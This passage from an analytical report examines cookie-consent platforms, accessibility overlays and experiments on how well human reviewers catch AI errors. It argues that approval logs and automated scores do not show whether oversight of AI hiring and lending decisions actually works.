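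The vendors' advertising also appealed to customers' marketing interests. Crownpeak described its banners as "Made for Marketers" and its competitors' as made for compliance or privacy. CookiePro offered to "maximize opt-in" and sold a test that compared the consent rates of two designs. Toth and colleagues see a conflict of interest because the vendor promises both to collect valid consent and to protect the customer's advertising income, which falls when visitors refuse.

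The sample is incomplete, partly because the researchers were open about being researchers. OneTrust refused them a trial of its main paid service, LiveRamp declined to take part, and TrustArc did not reply within a month. Some of the more expensive products they could not test may have had better defaults.

### Whether banners have improved

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) report the longest series in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries, at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

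That is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of those sites still didn't offer both options six years after the GDPR took effect. The figures aren't comparable with the 11.8% from 2019, because Dimova and colleagues counted a reject option on any page of the banner. A manual check of 500 sites also showed that their method had detected only 53% of the banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

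Over the same six years, the share of sites using a consent platform rose from 11.6% to 40.3%. Dimova and colleagues attribute the spread of reject options mostly to website owners rather than to the software, because these options became more common at a similar pace on sites that had built their own banners. They also reason that if the vendors had been responsible, nearly all the customers of a major platform would have switched to offering a reject option at some point, which never happened.

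Their first argument is stronger than their second. A vendor could improve its default and still have many customers who kept an old banner or removed the new button. In 2024, a reject option appeared on 55% of Cookiebot banners and 49% of OneTrust banners, but on only 27% of banners that site owners had built themselves and 13% of those using Cookies Consent, a free tool. The choice of platform may therefore have had some effect, but owners who already cared about compliance may also have been more willing to pay for Cookiebot.

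Complaints and fines seem to have had more influence than product updates. In May 2021, the campaign group noyb targeted 500 websites that used OneTrust, and by August 42% of them had fixed problems. The platform's overall rate rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Dimova and colleagues think the website owners made the changes, because noyb had written to them. France's data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Google and Meta at the end of 2021 because refusing cookies on their sites was harder than accepting them. Reject options became noticeably more common on French sites within three months, and had increased noticeably again by September 2022.

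Across countries, compliance was more closely correlated with having published guidance on banners (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). This might encourage the British regulator to finish its guidance on human involvement. But in France, Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump after CNIL issued its recommendation on cookies or after the grace period for following it ended. The correlation may also exist because countries that publish guidance take privacy more seriously. One of the researchers works at CNIL, which has an interest in the finding that its fines worked.

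A reject button does little good if the site tracks the visitor anyway. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) built a system that follows a cookie banner through several steps and checks which cookies the site sets. They looked for older tricks and nine newer ones, including fake opt-outs, charges for opting out and obstacles to withdrawing consent. Sites frequently obstructed withdrawal, and often set cookies before the visitor had chosen or after they had explicitly refused. Compliance has therefore improved most clearly in what a visitor or regulator can see at a glance.

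### Whether buying the tool protected the buyer

Three cases that ended in 2025 suggest that privacy regulators have been less willing to accept the use of a well-known product or an industry standard as a defence than American judges were to accept employers' grievance procedures.

The European case concerned the standard itself, a framework that IAB Europe had presented as a way for advertisers and websites to comply with the GDPR. In February 2022, the Belgian data-protection authority ruled that the framework did not comply with the regulation, partly because the information it gave users was too vague, and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe argued that it had only written a standard and was not responsible for the personal data that others handled under it. The EU's Court of Justice largely disagreed in March 2024, ruling that a consent string can be personal data and that IAB Europe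 could share legal responsibility for it with the companies using the framework.

The case then returned to the Market Court in Brussels, which annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds in May 2025 but confirmed IAB Europe's joint responsibility for recording users' preferences and kept the fine. The court rejected the authority's broader claim that IAB Europe was also jointly responsible for what advertisers did with the data afterwards. An organisation that writes a compliance standard can therefore be liable for how the standard handles data, and adopting the standard does not guarantee that a website complies with the law.

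The legal role of the platform vendors is less clear. IAB Europe classes them as "processors", which act on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties than the "controllers" that decide why and how to use the data. *What are Consent Management Platforms under the GDPR*, by Santos, Nouwens and colleagues, examines whether that label fits what the vendors do. A vendor that decides which 751 companies appear on a list by default seems to do more than follow instructions.

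In California, the regulator pursued the software vendors' customers. State law lets a website track visitors until they opt out, but opting out must not take more steps than opting back in. Honda used a OneTrust tool on its American websites. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) found that a visitor needed two clicks to turn off advertising cookies and one to turn them back on. Honda agreed to pay $632,500 and to add a "reject all" button.

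At most $250,000 of that sum concerned the cookie tool. The order attributes the other $382,500 to Honda's treatment of 153 people who had made privacy requests through a web form or an agent, at $2,500 each. It does not itemise the $250,000, which may also cover Honda's failure to produce contracts with advertising companies. OneTrust was not a party to the case, and the order does not state whether OneTrust or Honda had chosen the settings. Honda settled without admitting liability.

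California's privacy agency fined Todd Snyder, a menswear retailer, $345,178, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Fines Clothing Retailer $345,000* (2025). For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who clicked the link to set their cookie preferences saw a banner that vanished immediately. The same fault made the site ignore automatic opt-out signals from visitors' browsers. Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025) quotes the agency's finding that the company "would have known" about the fault if it had been monitoring its website.

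The company had relied on outside privacy tools without checking that they worked. According to the National Law Review, the agency's head of enforcement responded that "using a consent management platform doesn't get you off the hook for compliance". This is a very clear warning to buyers, though no court has ruled on that position because both California cases ended in settlements.

The agency could count the clicks on a banner or see that it disappeared, whereas the judges in Edelman's sample often had to rule on a manager's motives. A regulator looking at an approval log would lose that advantage unless it also tested the reviewers. Honda's settlement contains a possible model. The company had to consult a designer who would test how people used its privacy forms, with methods such as A/B testing, which CookiePro had sold as a way to raise consent rates.

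### Defaults, settings and advertising money

A bad banner can result from the vendor's default, the customer's setting or the income that both want to protect. The evidence on defaults is good, because only the vendor had configured the banners on the empty test sites. Defaults also spread quickly. No QuantCast site in the 2019 scan counted inaction as consent, so one company's design seems to have determined this for 279 websites.

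Customers' own settings matter too. Many of the OneTrust customers that noyb contacted fixed their banners within about three months, and presumably could have done so earlier. Websites that built their own banners offered a reject option less often than customers of the two largest platforms, so removing the vendors would not solve the problem. Some website owners may never have understood the settings, but others probably did.

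Advertising income gives both vendors and their customers a reason to leave a bad setting in place. A hypothetical news site shows its banner to a million people a month and earns an extra cent from each one who accepts. If its visitors behave like the participants in the 2019 experiment, removing "reject all" from the first page would bring in about 220,000 more acceptances, worth €2,200 a month. In 2021, Cookiebot's cheapest paid plan cost €9 a month. Raising the consent rate by even one percentage point would earn the site another €100 a month, which gave vendors a reason to advertise consent rates.

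These causes need different remedies. A regulator can correct a default by dealing with a few vendors, as Nouwens and colleagues and Dimova and colleagues both recommend. Correcting customers' settings requires inspections or complaints for each site. Neither remedy removes the financial motive, which helps explain why newer tricks appeared as leaving out the reject button became riskier.

### How far the comparison with AI oversight goes

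Cookie-consent software and AI oversight software meet the law in a similar way. "Freely given" consent and "meaningful" involvement both describe something about a person's decision that software cannot record directly, so the software records a click. Neither website visitors nor loan applicants have a say in which software is used. Defaults are likely to matter in AI oversight as well, since a bank that buys a review screen may keep the vendor's layout, just as many QuantCast customers apparently kept the default list of advertisers.

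Human oversight of AI differs from cookie consent in how much outsiders can observe. Matte and colleagues could refuse consent on hundreds of sites and compare what they had clicked with what the platform stored. Nobody outside a bank can run the same test on its queue of loan applications. A researcher who has just clicked "reject" also knows what the record should contain. An inspector could create cases with known answers by planting errors, but would need the bank's cooperation or the legal power to insist on it. Campaign groups, whose pressure did much to improve banners, would therefore find it harder to press for better oversight.

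The financial motive also differs, because a refused cookie nearly always costs the website money, while a bank can profit from correcting a mistaken loan refusal. The cookie results are therefore probably too pessimistic for lending. They may be a better guide to recruitment, where employers have less to gain from correcting their mistakes.

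## Tests of accessibility widgets and automated checkers

In the best-known American case over accessibility overlays, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued the vendor, whereas regulators in the cookie cases pursued a trade body and companies that used consent software. An overlay, or widget, is a script marketed as automatically fixing a website's barriers for disabled visitors. As with cookie banners, outsiders can test how well it works. Several researchers have compared the score that software gives a page with what happens when a person tries to use the page.

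### The guidelines and the widget

The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc* explains how they work. Each criterion has one of three levels. Level A covers the basics, AA goes further, and AAA includes criteria that some content cannot meet. A website conforms at level AA, which US federal agencies must reach, only if it meets every applicable A and AA criterion. One criterion requires that everything work from a keyboard, because some people can't use a mouse. Another requires a text description, known as alt text, for images. Blind visitors hear it through a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud.

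An overlay is a script that alters a web page in the visitor's browser when the page loads, leaving the website's own code unchanged. It typically adds a button that opens a menu for larger text, stronger contrast or paused animations. Some overlays also use AI to write missing alt text, label form fields and repair keyboard navigation.

Software can easily check whether an image has alt text, because it only has to look for a piece of code, but judging whether the text is useful is harder. A file name, for example, counts as alt text, but a blind visitor learns nothing from it. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility*, a 2025 chapter based on a monthly crawl of 17 million websites, reports that about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as ".jpg", typically because publishing software inserted the file name.

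A checker can also search for file extensions. It would have more trouble detecting the error in "Brown bread on white ceramic plate", which the FTC alleged was among the alt texts for pictures of filet mignon and bison filets. A current AI model given the picture would probably detect that mistake, but the right description also depends on why the picture is there. A photograph of a steak might need the name of the dish on a menu, the colour of the meat in a recipe, and no description where it is only decoration.

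### How much the checkers find

Automated checkers look for barriers but do not change the page. *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes how the UK's Government Digital Service ran ten checkers on a page it had built with 143 deliberate failures. The service later updated the results in *How do automated accessibility checkers compare*, which covers 13 tools. accessiBe, an overlay vendor, advertised a much higher figure for the share of WCAG's requirements its product could handle.

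| Publisher | Basis of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, 2017 | Best of 10 tools on 143 planted barriers, counting errors and warnings | 37% |
| Same test | Best tool, also counting prompts for a person to check something | 41% |
| Same test | Barriers that at least one of the 10 tools noticed | 71% |
| Government Digital Service, 2018 | Best of 13 tools on 142 planted barriers, counting definite failures | 40% |
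| Same test | Best tool, also counting potential barriers for a person to check | 50% |
| accessiBe's advertising | 30% of requirements immediately and 70% within 48 hours; the FTC's complaint quotes no method | 100% |

The weakest tool in the 2018 results found 13% of the barriers. Another, FAE, found 28%, or 50% if its prompts for manual checks are included. A prompt to check whether a description is accurate helps, but a person still has to compare the description with the picture.

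Specialists who commented on the British test disagreed about its value. Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a World Wide Web Consortium group on testing methods, objected that checkers are not designed for such an unrealistic page. He added that a tool can miss fewer barriers if it produces more false alarms, and that the percentages do not show this tradeoff. Steve Green thought the results made checkers look too good, because the page had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls. In his experience, these cause many serious problems and checkers handle them badly.

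A company could publish a high percentage of this kind in good faith, because the figure depends heavily on which barriers are on the page. Suppose a shop's website has 90 photographs without alt text and ten other barriers, each of a different kind and none detectable by software. A checker that flags the photographs has found 90% of the barriers but only one of the eleven kinds, and a customer who navigates by keyboard may still be unable to pay.

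The British figures are also old. Language models can now help with accessibility, but the review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) found that most research covers narrow tasks, such as writing alt text or suggesting a fix in one place. The field has few shared benchmarks that would give figures comparable to the British ones.

### Overlays in use

For *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays* (2025), Hartman and Gorichanaz built two websites with known errors and added three overlays. According to automated tests, the overlays improved accessibility, but when the researchers tested the pages with a keyboard and a screen reader, they found that major errors remained. The overlays did best at supplying alt text and correcting form fields, but had substantial drawbacks even there. In *Future Imperfect* (2026), a longer paper with a similar design, the researchers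 found numerous severe errors on pages that the overlays reported as "100% compliant".

The experiment shows that an automated score can rise while serious barriers remain. It used two purpose-built websites, so it cannot show how often overlays fail across the web.

*Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, Kubesch's 2024 talk about her master's thesis, describes a test of overlays on a copy of a real music festival's website. The site had 26 violations at levels A and AA. The overlays' automatic changes fixed two, but one product introduced two new ones, so the site ended up with 24 or 26, depending on the overlay. One overlay turned a bold sentence in the middle of a paragraph into a heading, which confuses people who navigate by headings. It also described a drawing of a human ear as "A close-up of a cat's face".

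Kubesch then asked 21 people with permanent visual impairments to use websites with overlays. More than a third never noticed an overlay, and these participants rated the websites' usability highest. Ratings were lower among those who noticed an overlay and lowest among those who activated it. People who were already struggling may have been more likely to look for help, so the pattern does not prove that the overlays caused the lower ratings.

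Eleven participants wanted to keep using only their own devices and settings, six wanted to use an overlay as well, and one wanted to rely on overlays alone, though that person had never noticed one during the study. The others were unsure or did not comment. Kubesch suggests that some participants still liked the idea of overlays because volunteers for accessibility research tend to be positive about new tools, and because people who meet barriers on most websites want something to work. The overlays did help in places. For example, one put a black background behind text that some participants had been unable to read.

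The largest of these user studies, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara, 2024), surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 of them. Of the 34 who rated an overlay's effectiveness, 16 called it "not at all effective", eight "not very", seven "somewhat" and three "very". About 42% of all respondents had stopped using websites with overlays or visited them less. The most common reason was that the site had become less accessible, according to Shinohara's summary, *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (CREATE, 2024). An overlay's built-in screen reader could speak at the same time as the one the visitor already used. Some people encountered this on websites they had to use, such as those of utility companies.

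The researchers recruited partly through the National Federation of the Blind, which had banned accessiBe from its national convention in 2021, according to a headline listed in Roselli's *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*. Respondents may therefore have been more hostile to overlays than blind people generally. The interviewees also knew a lot about technology. The 42% is a weak estimate for the whole population, but the conflict between two screen readers is a specific fault regardless of anyone's opinion of the industry.

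### What the FTC alleged against accessiBe

accessiBe sold its overlay, accessWidget, mainly on a plan that cost $490 a year. In a YouTube advertisement, the company said it let every business meet American disability law and WCAG "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". The visitor's menu would supposedly handle 30% of the guidelines and the AI the other 70%, and the software would scan the site again every 24 hours to keep it compliant.

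The FTC alleged that websites using accessiBe's widget still had basic failures. On some, a keyboard user could enter the search box but not leave it. A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button and read the down payment on a mortgage calculator as "text". The widget did not repair PDFs, audio or video unless the customer bought additional services, which the FTC said accessiBe disclosed only in places such as its terms of service and blog posts, if at all. The FTC also alleged that in internal tests, accessiBe's staff found errors on nearly all the websites they examined, which would mean the company had good evidence that its advertising was wrong.

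The FTC also alleged that accessiBe paid for reviews that looked independent. The company paid Webdesigner Depot, an online magazine, $1,900 for one and approved the text before publication. The magazine disclosed the partnership only after readers complained, in small print at the end of the review. A review on another site cost $850. According to the complaint, accessiBe or people acting for it sometimes asked publishers to leave out the disclosure, and a marketing company tried to push criticism lower in Google's results.

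The FTC's claims against accessiBe remain allegations. The agency issued its complaint because it had "reason to believe" that the company had broken the law, and accessiBe settled before any judge ruled. LFLegal's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025), an article by the disability-rights lawyer Lainey Feingold, says the agency "found" violations and calls the payment a fine. But in letters to members of the public, the FTC (2025) wrote that the order "settles charges" and described the payment as consumer redress. The academic tests make the alleged defects easy to believe but do not establish what happened on the websites in the complaint.

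The FTC announced the proposed settlement in January 2025, and the commissioners approved the final order in April by three votes to none. accessiBe had to pay $1 million. It may still sell the widget, but it may not claim without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant. It also may not present paid reviews as independent. The order lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports, according to Mondaq.

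Roselli, a long-standing critic of overlays, compares the $1 million payment with accessiBe's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million and argues that other vendors may treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. accessiBe's home page at one point claimed 167,743 customers, who would each get about $6 if they all shared the money equally. The FTC told commenters who wanted a larger payment that the restrictions on future claims were part of the remedy. Those restrictions could cost accessiBe more than the payment, since the promise of full compliance was its main selling point.

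### Counting lawsuits

Many website owners buy an overlay because they fear a lawsuit under the Americans with Disabilities Act. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counts 5,114 digital-accessibility cases filed in US courts in 2025. Its monthly figures for cases against companies that used widgets add up to 1,416, or 28%. UsableNet sells accessibility services that compete with overlays. Another tracker, the *2025 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap*, counted only 1,432 cases but found overlays on 37% of the websites, which would be about 530.

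UsableNet concludes that widgets do not reduce legal risk, but its count includes only companies that were sued, so it cannot show whether widgets affect that risk. If 28% of comparable online shops used a widget and widgets made no difference, one would expect those shops to receive 28% of the lawsuits. If 40% used one, the same share of lawsuits would mean that shops with widgets were sued less often than the rest.

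The 28% can't be fairly compared with HTTP Archive's finding that about 2% of desktop websites have overlays. The sites HTTP Archive checked include blogs and foreign companies that no American plaintiff would sue, while 70% of UsableNet's cases concerned online shops. Shops that expect a lawsuit may be more likely to buy an overlay, and some probably buy one after their first case. UsableNet found that 1,427 of the year's cases, 45% of the federal total, were against companies that had been sued before. A fair comparison would follow similar shops with and without overlays over the same period.

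The lawsuits do show that a company can be sued even if it uses an overlay. Bloomsybox, an online flower company, subscribed to the overlay vendor UserWay in July 2023. A disabled person sued the company that December, and Bloomsybox then sued UserWay (LFLegal, 2025). A buyer in this position has to deal with the customer's claim before trying to recover its losses from the vendor. The law firm Hinckley Allen concludes from the accessiBe order that owners who rely on automated tools must check for themselves that their websites remain accessible.

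### The vendors' defence, and the market since the order

The best argument for overlays is their low price. accessiBe's comparison page listed rival services at up to $60,000 a year, which a small florist could hardly afford. Companies with under $25 million in annual revenue were the targets in 64% of the cases UsableNet counted. *ADA Website Accessibility Lawsuits Likely to Continue to Surge*, by the law firm Olshan, argues that a shop with hundreds of products can hardly guarantee that every link works with every screen reader, and that federal law offers no clear standard or safe harbour.

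In *Overlays and Accessibility*, the vendor AudioEye cites an estimate of 252,000 new websites a day and argues that manual work alone cannot keep up. The company concedes that overlays often fail to address the underlying problems, especially when vendors market them as complete solutions. It recommends combining software with human experts and repairs to the code, which is sensible advice, although AudioEye sells that combination.

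A cheap partial repair can be worth buying if the seller is clear about which part it covers. One of Kubesch's participants thought an overlay might help on a hotel's computer, where their usual settings were unavailable, and called it "probably better than nothing". But an overlay is not better than nothing for a visitor whose screen reader worked until the overlay was installed. As one commenter on the FTC's order pointed out, an owner who believes the website is already compliant also has little reason to pay for proper repairs.

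The order has not obviously reduced demand. HTTP Archive found that overlay use rose slightly in 2025, with accessiBe and UserWay still among the leading vendors. But BITV-Test, a German testing service, stopped testing websites that use overlays and no longer allows its certification mark on them. Carleton University considered an overlay but decided against it.

Some researchers are instead building AI tools for visitors to use. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) presents AskEase, an assistant that gives screen-reader users step-by-step guidance without changing the original interface. It avoids the conflict between two screen readers, but the website's owner still has to fix the barriers.

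### What carries over to AI oversight

Software can check for missing alt text cheaply, and the check is useful. Problems arose when vendors sold the part of accessibility that software can check as if it were the whole duty. Governance software can similarly confirm that an override button exists, that every refusal carries a reviewer's name and that the training log is complete. A dashboard could show 100% on all three while the loan officers at the illustrative bank missed 48 of 50 wrong refusals. If an applicant then sued, the bank would be in much the same position as Bloomsybox.

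Hartman and Gorichanaz discovered the remaining barriers by trying to use the pages themselves. Planted errors would be the equivalent test for loan officers.

The FTC's approach could also apply to a vendor that promised to make any bank's AI oversight compliant, since a regulator could ask for the evidence behind the claim without first proving that a customer had broken the law. That case would be harder, because WCAG has specific criteria for testing a page, while Article 14 sets no catch rate or review time to test the promise against.

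People affected by poor oversight are also less able to expose it than people affected by inaccessible websites. A blind customer who gets stuck at the checkout knows at once that something is wrong and can tell a court which button failed. An applicant refused a loan usually has no way to learn whether the loan officer opened her file. Some accessibility failures are hidden too. A blind visitor who hears that a picture shows a cat's face has no reason to suspect that it is a drawing of an ear.

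## Experiments on human reviewers and on paid inspectors

The example of loan officers who missed 48 of 50 wrong refusals is hypothetical, but researchers have tested real people on AI recommendations. The researchers know in advance which recommendations are wrong or discriminatory, so they can measure how often people catch them. An approval log doesn't include that information.

### Professionals working with a biased AI

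The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. They had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, then play a game in which each received money from a lender and decided how much to pay back. The sums stood in for work performance and the repayments for creditworthiness. The team used these results to train "generic" models, which took gender and nationality into account, and "fair" models, which did not. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

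Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

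Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With a generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, despite a warning.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, describes human oversight alone as insufficient to prevent discrimination and suggests that it may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. But participants often didn't follow the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A bank that applied the generic model automatically would probably have discriminated against women much more than the participants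 did. The reviewers seem to have weakened the bad model's influence without removing it, and they weakened the good model's influence too.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either model, and those who had a model earned no more than those who worked alone. In their conclusion, Gaudeul and colleagues also blame participants for overriding the fair models to suit their own preferences. Those preferences did affect participants' choices, but no more with a model than without one.

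In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. Loan officers have the same problem, since they can't find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

One experiment can't settle the question for hiring and lending, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions remain scarce. One of them works for the Danish job site Jobindex.

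### What affects how many errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured catch rates directly in *Bias in the Loop*. They gave each of 2,784 American online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included deliberate errors. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

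The catch rate depended on the type of error. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A loan officer might similarly notice a mistyped income but miss that the model had applied the wrong rule to a self-employed applicant.

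Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Software that requires a reason for every override, which the British regulator recommends and Sprinto sells, likewise makes approving easier than overriding. A bank could even out the effort by asking for a short reason either way.

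A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small or workers were already trying. Workers sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

The results on review time are mixed. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on both the answers they got right and those they got wrong. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. In the earlier cost example, a twelve-minute review counted as careful and a one-minute review as careless, but a minimum review time would not guarantee that anyone noticed more.

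People doing their own jobs may be more careful than online workers, who have little reason to care about emissions tables. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that resembled their work. Three of the nine studies that found bias had also tested experts on such tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. The comparison is imperfect because most of the studies that found bias used prediction tasks, which are harder.

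Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Cases of following incorrect advice made up 9.0% of the public's results and 3.9% of the cadets'. But the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, and they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may have existed before they enrolled. In lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, concluded from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. This supports keeping loan officers, but a case study of this kind does not measure what share of errors they catch.

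The design of the review screen also affects how well people check AI recommendations. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely on AI less blindly if they must decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than working out the answer alone. A loan officer can check "declared income does not match payslip" in a minute, but could check little using a chart of how much weight the model gave to 30 factors.

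Vendors have a reason not to sell interfaces that help reviewers catch more errors. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which people gave lower ratings to interfaces that forced them to think than to easier ones. A bank that asks its staff which product they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch fewer errors.

Some of these findings depend on how researchers define automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment, measured it by how often participants agreed with the AI, which includes cases where the AI was right and they should have agreed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) used a stricter definition. Participants estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI's help. The researchers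 counted automation bias only when a participant changed a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing incorrect AI advice. A bank could copy this method by recording each officer's decision before and after the officer sees the score.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A vendor that claims its approval screen produces effective oversight therefore needs evidence from a setting like the customer's.

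### Green's objection to oversight mandates

The American scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore make matters worse by giving legitimacy to faulty systems without fixing them. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and the agency and its vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

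Green was writing about governments, but a bank's board could reason the same way. It might reject a scoring model that wrongly refuses one good applicant in twenty, then accept it on hearing that an officer must confirm every refusal. If the officers catch only 4% of the mistakes, the board has adopted a bad model because of a check that leaves 96% of the wrongful refusals in place.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. They propose designing it better. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they divide the work among people who see different things. One person checks individual outputs, another looks for patterns over days or weeks, and a third enforces legal and contractual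 duties.

This division of work addresses one weakness in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A recruiter who sees 12 pairs of applicants is unlikely to notice a bias in her own choices, but someone who compares thousands of decisions could see that women were doing worse and have the model retrained.

Green's argument is weaker where errors are easy to see, since even online workers caught about four-fifths of the simpler mistakes in Beck and colleagues' tables. The case for better design depends on companies buying it, and the control libraries and approval features on sale give little sign that they do. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both want evidence. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and that the public should have a say. Walter (2023), the economist who complained that people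 treat oversight as a panacea, wrote in a policy brief that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test.

### Checklists and experiments

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4) into a careful checklist, with questions for a company on each item. These questions are much better than the ones most vendors ask. Those on automation bias, which Deeploy's oversight controls left out, cover what design choices reduce it and whether the screen shows several alternatives instead of a single prediction. Another question is whether reviewers can override outputs outside a predefined list of exceptional cases. A company would learn something by answering, but it could answer every question without finding out whether its recruiters notice a wrong ranking.

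Langer and colleagues, who compared checklists with experiments, add that a checklist could grow without limit, specifying a reviewer's skills, the length of a shift, the frequency of re-testing and so on. Without concrete standards, a company can also justify whatever it already does as the best available option.

Experiments require someone to know the right answer, which is simple for a mistyped income but not for fairness, where researchers have several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Results also carry over poorly between jobs. Langer and colleagues contrast the overseer of a self-driving car, who must stay alert for hours, with a recruiter or lender, who may need training in moral reasoning. They suggest that regulators may have to rely on reviews that combine many studies, which takes years. A bank with a narrower question, such as how many wrong refusals its own officers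 catch, can get an answer sooner.

### Two reviewers with equally complete logs

In a hypothetical example, two loan officers, Anna and Marc, each review 1,000 applications that an AI has recommended refusing. Their bank has hidden 50 errors in each set, all recommendations to refuse applicants who clearly qualify. Both logs record a name, a time and a decision for every case, so a governance platform would give both officers a green check.

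| | Anna | Marc |
|---|---|---|
| Cases signed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Catch rate, with 95% interval | 80% (67 to 89%) | 10% (4 to 21%) |
| Correct refusals wrongly reversed | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Total reversals in the log | 135 | 24 |

The intervals allow for luck. With *n* planted errors and a measured catch rate *p*, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the limits as

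*[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The two officers' intervals are far apart, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. If the bank had planted only ten errors each, and Anna had caught eight and Marc one, the intervals would run from 49 to 94% and from 2 to 40%. That is enough to tell them apart, but not to say much about how good either of them is.

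The catch rate is not enough to judge a reviewer, since an officer who reversed every refusal would catch all 50 errors and be useless. Anna wrongly reversed 95 correct refusals, so most of her 135 reversals are mistakes, and a manager who looked only at her reversals might think she was the worse reviewer. She catches 35 more errors than Marc and raises 76 more false alarms, so she is the better reviewer if missing an error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm (76 divided by 35). The bank and the applicants may disagree about that ratio, since a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant, while a bad loan costs the bank money and can also leave the borrower in debt.

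A manager could not replace this test by counting reversals. A third officer who reversed 135 refusals at random would match Anna's total but catch about seven errors.

### Hiding errors among real applications

Measuring a catch rate of around 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors. At one error in every 20 cases, that means 5,000 cases. If the bank ran the test as a separate exercise, at twelve minutes a case and €40 an hour, it would pay for 1,000 hours, or €40,000. If it hid the errors among real applications that the officers had to review anyway, it would pay for only 50 extra hours of reviewing, or €2,000, plus the work of preparing the files. The bank could spread the errors across a team, but it would then learn the team's average and little about each officer.

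The cheaper version needs more care because the other applicants are real. If the bank altered a genuine application and the officer missed the error, the applicant could be wrongly refused unless the bank intercepted the decision before a letter went out. Inventing an applicant avoids that risk, but someone must keep her file out of the credit-reference system and the accounts, and make it realistic enough that officers do not recognise it as a test.

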